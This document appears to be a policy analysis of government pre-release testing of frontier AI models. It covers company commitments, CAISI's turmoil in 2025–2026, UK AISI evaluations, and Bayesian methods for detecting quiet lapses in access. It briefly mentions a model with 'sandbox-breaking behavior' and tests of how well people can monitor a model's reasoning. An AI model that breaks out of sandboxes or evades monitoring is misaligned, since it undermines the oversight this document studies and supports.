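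| Indicator | Companies that scored | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Sharing information with government | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |

All 16 companies scored on the first indicator because they had joined a consortium run by CAISI's predecessor. The researchers did not count membership as sharing information with government, because they found no evidence that companies gave officials non-public information through the consortium. They also excluded sales to government, testimony to Congress and answers to enforcement investigations. Meta argued that publishing material about its models met the commitment, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond public disclosure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed,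 because of the testing agreements they had signed in August 2024.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company could have briefed officials every month and still scored zero if it never mentioned the briefings publicly. The researchers note that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government. This is a realistic possibility for Google and Microsoft, which both scored zero here, because both had made the Bletchley commitment and Britain's policy is to keep such details confidential.

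A point doesn't prove much about access either, because the indicator doesn't measure how many models OpenAI and Anthropic delivered, how early they delivered them, or which safeguards were removed. A company could quietly let its agreement lapse and keep the point as long as the announcement stayed online.

The results are also nearly two years old. Google and Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, so they would presumably now earn the point too, which would double the share to 25%.

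### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because the signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. A list that METR compiled around that time has these results for the 20 signatories:

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
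| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. Seven companies had published nothing. Three of them, 01.AI, MiniMax and Nvidia, had a fair excuse because they had joined only that month. The other four, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, had signed almost nine months earlier, in May 2024.

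At least one company seems to have published its policy late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with published policies, up from eleven. That still left about eight of the 20 signatories without a full framework.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, used a different method and reached a harsher verdict. It announced in a press release of 19 February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). METR lists two of these three companies as having published a framework.

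The lists don't contradict each other. METR records whether a company has published a document, and warns that listing one is not an endorsement of its substance. The Midas Project compares what a company published with what it had promised, such as thresholds for intolerable risk. Meta could therefore meet the deadline by METR's measure and fall short by the Midas Project's. METR's approach is easier to replicate, but it treats thorough and vague frameworks the same. The Midas Project's approach can distinguish them, though two careful readers might grade the same document differently.

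## How access fails on the government's side

A government can fail to test frontier models even when every developer honors its commitment to provide access. Suppose five developers each offer officials six unreleased models a year, and the testing agency has three teams that each need five weeks per model. In a 50-week working year, the teams can test all 30 models. If one team leaves for better-paid jobs, the agency can test only 20, and the other ten launch without a government test.

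The agency in this invented example has lost receiving capacity, meaning the staff, money, mandate and independence it needs to use the access companies offer. Other changes inside a government reduce the access itself, or make it harder for the public to see how much access and capacity the government has. CAISI's history since January 2025 includes all three kinds of change.

| Date | Change | Who acted | How the public learned of it | What it reduced |
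|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | End of a legal duty to report to the government | The president | Official publication | Access |
| June 2025 | New name and mission | The Commerce secretary | Official statement | Capacity, slightly |
| April 2026 | Removal of a new director | The White House or the Commerce Department | Press reports | Capacity |
| May 2026 | Removal of the announcement of three agreements | CAISI, on White House instructions | A dead link that reporters noticed | Public view |
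| June 2026 | Halt to public reports | White House officials | Press reports | Public view |
| July 2026 | Resignation of the next director | The director | A press report, then confirmation | Capacity |
| October–November 2026 | Move of senior staff towards the White House | The White House and the Commerce Department | Press reports | Independence, perhaps in exchange for influence |
| Yearly | Flat budget of $10 million | Congress | Public spending decisions | Capacity |

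Congress voted on only one of these changes, the budget. The administration announced the first two itself, but the public first learned of the five dated 2026 from reporters.

### The end of the reporting duty

For about a year, the United States went beyond voluntary access and required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. President Biden imposed the requirement in Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and how their models did in safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time.

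The administration began applying the requirement in January 2024, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Developers did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so their results would probably be hard to compare. The requirement also gave officials only information, without letting them use the models. In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Biden left office before the bureau finished it.

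President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty without a vote because Biden had created it without one. In *Early Trump AI Moves Come in a Complex Regulatory Landscape*, Kappos, Norris and Rosenthal-Larrea (2025) advised companies to keep complying with Biden-era regulations until new ones took shape. That advice was sensible for finished regulations, but the quarterly reporting rule had never been finalized.

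This is the clearest loss of access in CAISI's history, though its extent varied by company. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements five months earlier, and those stayed in effect. Google, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement with the center until May 2026. For more than 15 months, officials therefore had no reporting duty or known testing agreement to rely on with these three companies and could see only what the companies chose to share. The public lost much less because it had never seen the reports.

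### A new name and a wider mission

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". No statute had established the institute, so he could change its name and duties himself.

His list of duties included testing for dangerous abilities, but also assessing foreign AI systems, tracking international competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By March 2026 these other duties seemed to dominate. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: helping AI spread through the American economy, making other countries more receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.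 The slides didn't explicitly list testing American models for dangerous abilities before release, and the closest focus area was secure deployment.

Less than six weeks later, CAISI announced three new testing agreements and a total of more than 40 completed evaluations. The slides evidently did not reflect how its staff spent their time. The new mission did not end any company's cooperation, but work on Chinese competition probably left staff less time for unreleased American models, which matters more at CAISI than it would at a larger agency.

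### People and money

CAISI is very small. *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold's August 2026 article for CNN, put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. The British institute has about three times as many staff.

Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and its British counterpart differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million, two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reports that the British budget is "almost six times" CAISI's, and the Associated Press reports "about eight times". Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

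If its budget stays flat, a government can gain access to more developers' models while becoming less able to use that access. CAISI had testing agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026, so its regular funding per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million. This measure is crude, since CAISI has other duties and one developer may release far more models than another.

The center also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his new-staff paperwork. Her sources said the department made the decision, but the Wall Street Journal's sources, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, said the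 White House had abruptly asked him to resign. Tom's Hardware relayed a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Burns was in the job for four days, after moving across the country and giving up his Anthropic shares.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* noted that the department gave no reason for the resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director 20 days earlier, took on CAISI as well. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but in November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*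 still described the post as unfilled.

Testers can run tests without a permanent director, and the Journal and Transformer both reported in the summer that CAISI's testing continued. The damage is more likely to come later, when CAISI tries to hire. The people best able to test frontier models have often worked at one of the companies that build them. Burns gave up his shares and then lost the job, reportedly over his former employer, and anyone considering a similar move has to consider that. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July that such experts are already hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

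Staff can also become unavailable without leaving. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of CAISI's best-known experts, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The foundation said he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI but would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal is a proper response to a conflict of interest, but it means that a count of CAISI's experts includes one who can't help with model evaluations, CAISI's central task.

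UK AISI also lost capacity when it paused its riskiest hacking tests, but it published its reasons, so nobody had to infer the change from a missing report.

### What the public stopped seeing

On 11 May 2026, six days after the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the link to the announcement led to an error message. It later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters an immediate explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). In early June, NIST's list of CAISI news still had no entry for the agreements.

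Gold's sources later said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was planning. The agreements remained in place, and as far as anyone has reported, the deletion only reduced what the public could see. Anyone who relied on the official list in June could have concluded that the three companies had never signed or that the deals had collapsed.

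National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the June order into effect, according to the Journal. Some officials took this as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

Gold described a broader instruction for CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. The second part matters more for the government's own use of its access, because testers who can't attend the meetings can't explain to officials what a score means or correct someone who has misread it.

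Two other omissions suggested that CAISI was losing its place in these discussions. In June, the White House left CAISI out of the section on AI threats in a national security memo. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software flaws across government, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. Neither omission proves much, since the department could send CAISI's staff as its representatives, but both fit Gold's account of the meetings.

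#### A partial halt

CAISI could evidently still publish quickly when the model was foreign. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, nine days after completing it. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a week-old model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models may also have become less complete. Representative Ro Khanna complained in August that the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. Consistent with his complaint, the key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only its abilities, safeguards and security. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had told the center to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, but only "as appropriate". The companies' Seoul commitments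 use the same phrase, which is no more binding on a government than on the companies.

CAISI had published very little about American models even before the halt. NIST's news list in early June included two reports on pre-release tests of particular American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both from late 2024. Cairncross's instruction mostly kept CAISI from resuming a practice that had already become rare.

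In the Kimi K3 report, the institutes compared K3 with the most capable American models in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. The testers had the American models' outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. At least one of the two institutes therefore still had deeper access than an ordinary customer in July. The report doesn't establish whether either institute had received these models before their release.

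Officials had linked the halt to putting the order into effect, and the White House finished its testing framework by early August. If the halt was meant to last only until then, CAISI should have been free to publish again in the autumn. In November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped publishing its research. NIST has since put out draft guidance for comment, so that description is slightly too strong, but the guidance covers how to test models and doesn't include any test results.

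### Closer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters summarized a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the center.

That means the invitation came in about April, the month Burns lost his job. If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted it then, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing in June. His instruction looked like interference from outside the center, but it may have come from one of the center's own managers. Outsiders couldn't have known this, because the invitation did not become public until October.

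On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement may leave no written record, so the center can officially remain part of the Commerce Department while its staff take direction from elsewhere.

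Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, but the concern is reasonable because a change made before publication would be hard to spot, and a finding that was never published would be even harder to spot.

#### The case for the move

A government can test a model and still give the results little weight when it makes decisions about that model. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced model days before the administration restricted it in June 2026, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president. CAISI was too far from the people in charge for its results to matter much.

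A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for moving the three officials, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could also bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. Kratsios, one of the center's two reported co-managers, has already told Congress that the center would benefit from more resources.

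Britain's institute, UK AISI, has close ties to senior government. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. UK AISI has more money than CAISI and apparently more influence across government. Developers credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but listed none found by CAISI.

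The case for having security agencies test models rests mostly on what they know. An intelligence agency can compare a model's methods with those of real foreign hackers and test it with classified material. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, and national security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine a model like that before release. Lawfare reported in May that Cairncross's office had proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials resisted, and *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight".

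Moving the tests from CAISI to the NSA would not by itself reduce the government's access, and could increase it if developers trusted the NSA with more sensitive versions of their models. But some officials told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff for the work, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate it. The NSA specializes in hacking, and if biological testing shrank in the move, the government would learn more about the models' hacking risks but less about their biological ones.

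The public would probably be worse off either way. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with outside researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue under security agencies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

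An AI institute can be close to the government's leadership and intelligence agencies without being secretive. UK AISI has links to Downing Street and GCHQ and still publishes results on named American models. A similar arrangement in Washington might well leave the government better informed than it was in 2025. So far, the reported changes have brought CAISI's senior staff closer to the White House, but no budget increase has been published and reports on American models have not resumed. The drawbacks are therefore easier to document than the benefits.

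### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, was the first to object to the publication halt. On 26 June, he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with CAISI. He valued the public reports partly because CAISI had used them to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

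Two letters from Democrats followed in August. Five senators wrote on 3 August, mainly about how the administration decides to restrict a model's release. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they called its approach ad hoc and unpredictable and asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also complained that questions about the new testing framework remained open. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, eight days after the senators' deadline. CBS News reported that day that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had urged the White House to release it.

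In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for each of three reported actions affecting CAISI: the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of material on the testing agreements, and the block on assessment reports. He also asked how the department would handle the risks from Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director, and whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He requested a reply by 1 September.

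Partial answers to his first question have come out through the press, most of them from unnamed people:

- **Burns.** A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Other accounts point to his ties to Anthropic.
- **Fall.** The department said the job was always temporary. Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted him, but the department's account is of a resignation.
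- **The deleted announcement.** The White House thought it would conflict with the coming executive order.
- **The reports.** Officials wanted a pause while they carried out that order.

None of these explains why the center still had no permanent director in November, or why it had not resumed publishing reports on American models. The Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISI that month and received a general statement about American leadership in AI.

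Khanna wrote as the senior Democrat on a House committee that Republicans controlled, so he could not compel an answer. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents, including any written instructions to CAISI.

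## How an outsider could detect a quiet lapse

Outsiders cannot watch a government test a frontier model, but working access usually leaves public evidence, such as a line in a system card, a test report or a minister's answer. If this evidence stops appearing, access may have lapsed, or people may have stopped publishing. The ratings below are rough judgments based mostly on events since 2024.

| Trace | Speed | Reliability | Ease of faking or hiding |
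|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in a system card | Release day | Medium, since the wording is often vague | A false claim is risky, but an omission is easy |
| Government evaluation report | Weeks to months after release | High on whether testers had the model, lower on when they got it | Very hard to fake, easy to withhold |
| Agency web page and archived copies | Days | Low, since pages change for many reasons | Easy to delete, hard to delete from every archive |
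| Staffing and budget records | Yearly | High for receiving capacity, low for access | Hard to fake |
| Parliamentary answer | Weeks to months | High if the answer is definite | Lying is costly, evasion is easy |
| Freedom-of-information request | Months or longer | High if documents come out | Easy to withhold or black out |
| Whistleblower or leak | Unpredictable, sometimes days | Medium, better with several sources | One source can easily slant a story |
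| Independent tracker | Weeks to months | No better than the statements it collects | As easy as faking those statements |

Evaluation reports are the best evidence, because nobody can write a detailed one without using the model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted that UK AISI's December report on the two Astra models covered versions without the public guardrails, so the institute had more access than a customer. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the institute also admitted a configuration error had started the models further inside the simulated network than it intended. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for 89 days when the report appeared, so the report alone can't show that these tests came before its release.

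One report can be evidence of access to several models. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, it compared it with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so its score is better evidence of special access than the scores of publicly available models.

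System cards come out faster, usually on the day of release. A developer that falsely named a government tester would risk a public correction from the agency, and perhaps a deception case. That deterrent is now weaker in the United States, because an agency under orders not to communicate with the public can't easily correct a false claim.

Freedom-of-information laws let people request government records, but the American and British laws both have exemptions for national security and commercial secrets. In some cases an agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists. The White House's testing framework is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, so officials would need a ground other than classification for withholding it, such as protecting internal deliberations. A requester also has a better chance with a narrow request. For example,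 an agency would find it harder to justify withholding a letter that ends an agreement, because the letter contains no test results. A request for the number of models tested may fail because American agencies don't have to compile a figure they don't already have.

Leaks have been faster. The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times revealed the halt to CAISI's public reports a week after President Trump signed the June order. Leaks could become rarer if testing moves to intelligence agencies, where more of the work is classified and disclosing it may be a crime.

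METR lists companies' safety frameworks, but a framework can stay online long after testing stops. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) has the most useful format for detecting a lapse. It records who tested a model before release, what they tested, how deep their access was and how long it lasted.

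### What developers disclosed about models released in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released the four 2026 models and model families below. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, both from 2025, are there for comparison.

| Release | Disclosure about government testing | Before or after release | Length of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI tested capabilities and safeguards | Before | Two to three weeks for the outside tester with the longest access |
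| Gemini 3, late 2025 | Google did not name its outside testers at launch | Unclear | Not given |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government | Before | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | CAISI researchers tested its safeguards, according to a later company post | After the first release | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI tested its alignment and how well people can monitor it | Before | "Limited" |
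| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | UK AISI tested the underlying model | Before | Not reported |

None of the 2026 entries gives a number of days for a government tester. OpenAI could evidently have given one for Astra, since the same system card states that the private evaluator Apollo Research had three days. UK AISI's caveats are more informative. Besides its unfinished agent tests, the institute reported that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An outsider looking for signs of reduced access should compare these caveats from one model to the next.

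OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company "previewed" the models' capabilities to the government, but that could mean anything from a slide presentation to weeks of testing. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 is more definite, but it appears in *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post about an improved safeguard that the company had developed with the government. Someone who read only system cards could have missed it.

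The card for Astra shows that an omission can mislead outsiders about government access. Its sections on outside testing name UK AISI and several private evaluators, but not CAISI or any other American agency. Yet Sam Altman confirmed the same day that the US government had seen the model. A year earlier, OpenAI had named CAISI as a tester of GPT-5 and described their joint work at length in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI had become less open about American testing, but the government evidently hadn't lost access.

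UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1 in September, but two months later it tested Mythos 5.2 before release, along with METR and a firm called Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article doesn't mention CAISI, but a short news report can leave out a tester that the company named elsewhere.

"Tested before release" can also hide a difference between the tested and released versions. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on his blog thezvi, that METR's earlier report on Anthropic covered an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Outsiders would need to know which version the government received and when.

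Google disclosed less at launch. thezvi gave the company credit for publishing Gemini 3's safety results alongside the model, but couldn't see why it had not named the outside testers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind named three private firms, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among the outside testers of its models, including Gemini 3. The comparison leaves out Meta, Microsoft and xAI, so it can't show how common these gaps are across the industry.

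Anyone making such a comparison should save dated copies of the cards, because developers edit them. OpenAI made six entries in Astra's change log in the card's first month, and Anthropic has corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These logs help, but they record only the changes a company chooses to list.

Automated trackers can catch the rest. ConductAtlas (2026) stores time-stamped copies of pages, each with a hash, a string of characters computed from the page's contents that changes if even one letter does. On 5 September it flagged an edit to the GPT-5 card and rated it low severity because OpenAI had only changed links and references. A person still has to compare the two versions to judge whether an edit matters.

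### What silence can show

Silence is evidence of a lapse only if an outsider would otherwise have expected to hear something. Suppose that an agency with working access publishes reports at random times but at a steady average rate, *r*. The chance that it publishes none during a period *t* is

**e^(−rt)**

With one report every two months, *r* is 0.5 per month. Over five months, *rt* is 2.5 and e^(−2.5) is about 0.08, so there is about an 8% chance of no reports even if access continues.

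Now suppose an outsider starts with a 20% belief that access has lapsed and assumes that a lapse would stop all reports. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, compares how well each explanation predicts the silence:

**P(lapse | silence) = (0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.08) ≈ 0.75**

Five months of silence therefore raise the estimated probability of a lapse from 20% to about 75%, which is a good reason to start asking questions, though not proof.

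If officials order the agency to stop publishing, the same silence is worthless. The agency will publish nothing whether or not it still has access, so the 0.08 becomes 1:

**P(lapse | silence) = (0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.20**

The outsider's estimate is back at 20% and will stay there however long the silence lasts. The order removes a way of noticing a lapse without making one less likely.

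In practice, outsiders may not know whether such an order exists. Let *h* be the chance that someone has secretly halted publication even though access continues. The chance of silence with working access is then h + (1 − h)e^(−rt), which gives these results after five months:

| Chance of a secret halt (*h*) | Chance of silence if access continues | Belief in a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 75% |
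| 10% | 17% | 59% |
| 30% | 36% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even a modest suspicion of a halt takes much of the force out of the silence.

CAISI's record shows how badly the simple calculation can fail. In the last four months of 2024, it published two reports on pre-release tests of American models, or one every two months. An outsider who took this as the normal rate would have put the chance of a lapse at 75% by the end of May 2025 and above 99% a year later. But access had continued. CAISI got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later attacked the released version, as OpenAI described that September. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST.

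Averaging over a longer period avoids that false alarm but makes the method nearly useless. CAISI published two reports in the 21 months between the first testing agreements and the June 2026 order, or about 0.095 a month. At that rate, five months without a report raise the estimated probability of a lapse from 20% to only 29%, and reaching 75% would take about 26 months. CAISI's silence was therefore weak evidence of a lapse even before the order.

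Reports may also continue after a lapse, because an agency may still be publishing old results or may test a public model as an ordinary customer. If there is a 30% chance of at least one such report in the five months after a lapse, silence raises the estimated probability of a lapse to 68%, instead of the 75% that results from assuming a lapse stops all reports. For the same reason, a new report doesn't prove that officials are still getting models early.

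After an order to stop publishing, an outsider has to rely on sources the order doesn't cover. Developers can still mention tests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A foreign partner may publish, as UK AISI did jointly with CAISI in July. Employees may talk to reporters, and lawmakers can ask questions. Silence from CAISI's website, reports and spokespeople should count as one piece of evidence, because a single White House instruction could stop all three.

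Anthropic's post is strong evidence that CAISI could test an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026, but it is weaker evidence that CAISI still could in December, and it is no evidence about xAI.

### Two hard cases

#### The announcement that disappeared

The removal of CAISI's announcement in May 2026 looked like a sign that its three new agreements had collapsed. Suppose an outsider had put the chance of a collapse at 20% and thought the announcement was three times as likely to be removed if the agreements had collapsed as if they were intact. The removal would then have raised that estimate to 43%.

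Archived copies could have shown what NIST had announced, but not whether it was still true. Better evidence came in June, when the Hindustan Times article reported that testing continued and gave another reason for the removal. If such a report was four times as likely with access intact, the outsider's estimated probability of a lapse would have fallen to 16%, slightly below where it started. The ratios are invented, but the direction seems right, and the outsider would have been misled for only about a month.

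However, that evidence was about CAISI's work in general and didn't show that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the three companies in the deleted announcement, were delivering models. CAISI could have been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic while the new agreements went unused. An outsider should therefore have been fairly confident that CAISI was still testing, but less sure that the three companies were delivering models. To settle that, someone would have had to ask each company about a particular model.

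#### The framework with no duty to disclose

A lapse is harder to detect under the White House's confidential framework. CBS News noted that neither side has to disclose a review, so silence is normal from the start. If a developer releases a powerful model without mentioning a review, it may have taken part without saying so, declined to take part, or released a model that the framework doesn't cover.

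Economists argue that if companies can easily prove good news, those with good news will announce it, and everyone can assume the worst about the rest. This might help an outsider detect a lapse, because a developer that took part in a review might want the credit, as OpenAI apparently did. Suppose half of the developers that take part say so, and none falsely claims to have taken part. An outsider who initially sees a 20% chance that a company has declined should raise that estimate to 33% if the company is silent.

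That isn't much, and even this may be too high. The economists' argument assumes that companies are free to talk, but the terms of a review may bind them to confidentiality. A company may also not want customers to know that officials consider its model a security risk. OpenAI left an American review out of the account of outside testing in its Astra system card, even though its chief executive was willing to discuss the review.

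The best remaining option is to ask developers directly. After each major release, a reporter or lawmaker could ask every developer whether any US government body used the model before the public did, and for how many days. If a company answered for its last three models but refuses for the fourth, outsiders have a reason to look closer. A refusal reveals little if the company has never answered.

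### False alarms and reasons for secrecy

The alarm over Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly false. The first model card didn't mention outside testing, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, and Google had not answered direct questions about UK AISI a week earlier. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the institute never got the model. Google's August statement in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) showed that the institute did get it, but the suspicion that there was no testing before release was correct.

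An agency's own problems can look like a company's refusal to give access. For example, a gap in UK AISI's cyber reports in autumn 2026 could have come entirely from the institute's pause in its riskiest hacking tests. The institute had announced the pause, so an outsider could take it into account.

False alarms also become more likely as outsiders watch more companies. Suppose a tracker follows five developers and expects a government report on each every two months. Even if nothing is wrong, each developer has an 8% chance of going five months without one. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one of the five will look suspicious is about 35%. A tracker that published an accusation each time would soon lose credibility.

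Governments and developers have some good reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed finding could show attackers how to misuse a model or get round its safeguards. News of a test could reveal an unreleased product to competitors. If developers disclosed which models officials had designated as "covered", outsiders could compare those models' public scores on hacking tests and gradually work out roughly where the classified threshold lies. And some companies might offer less access if they expected every test to become a news story.

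Most of these reasons justify keeping the findings, the test methods or the launch date secret. They are much weaker reasons for hiding, months after a release, that a test took place. The classified threshold is the most difficult exception, because naming the models reviewed under the June order could help outsiders infer it. Publishing only the number of models reviewed would avoid most of that risk.

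### Disclosures that would restore the signal

The simplest remedy is for each agency to publish a yearly count of the models it tested before release. NIST published a figure of this kind in May 2026, so the government can hardly object that such numbers are too sensitive. But that figure covered more than pre-release tests, and one model might account for several evaluations. A better report would count models, cover a fixed year and include the number of major releases for comparison. For example, an agency could report that it tested 14 of the 18 major models its partners released, with a median of 12 days' access. If the next year's figures were 9 of 20 and four days, outsiders could see that access had shrunk without learning anything about the models.

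A total can still hide one company's withdrawal if another cooperates more. Publishing a count for each developer would fix this, but would somewhat reduce confidentiality. If even those counts are too sensitive to publish, an inspector general or a legislative committee could see the names in private and confirm the total.

The count would also be more informative if the agency had to publish it on a fixed date. Suppose the agency meets its deadline 95% of the time while access continues, and always misses it after a lapse. An outsider who thought a lapse was 20% likely would then think it 83% likely after a single missed deadline. Britain has partly adopted this approach. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of test results, and the government announced in December 2025 that it would become a regular publication (Department for Science, Innovation and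 Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). But the announcement didn't specify how often, so nobody can tell when the next edition is late.

A duty to announce the end of an agreement would work faster. It could require either party to publish the date within, say, 30 days, without giving reasons or describing any model, and the parties could write it into a voluntary agreement today. But it would miss the most common kind of quiet lapse, in which nobody ends the agreement and the developer just stops delivering models. The duty should therefore also apply when a developer releases a major model without first delivering it to the agency.

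Developers could add a standard entry to every system card, naming any government body that tested the model and stating whether the testing happened before release, how many days it lasted and which safeguards were removed. The Future of Life Institute entry for GPT-5 already contains most of this, so the format is practical. If every card had the entry, readers would notice a blank. Developers might need an exception to leave out the American agency for models under the June order, but the exception would have to be public, or readers would mistake a blank for a refusal.

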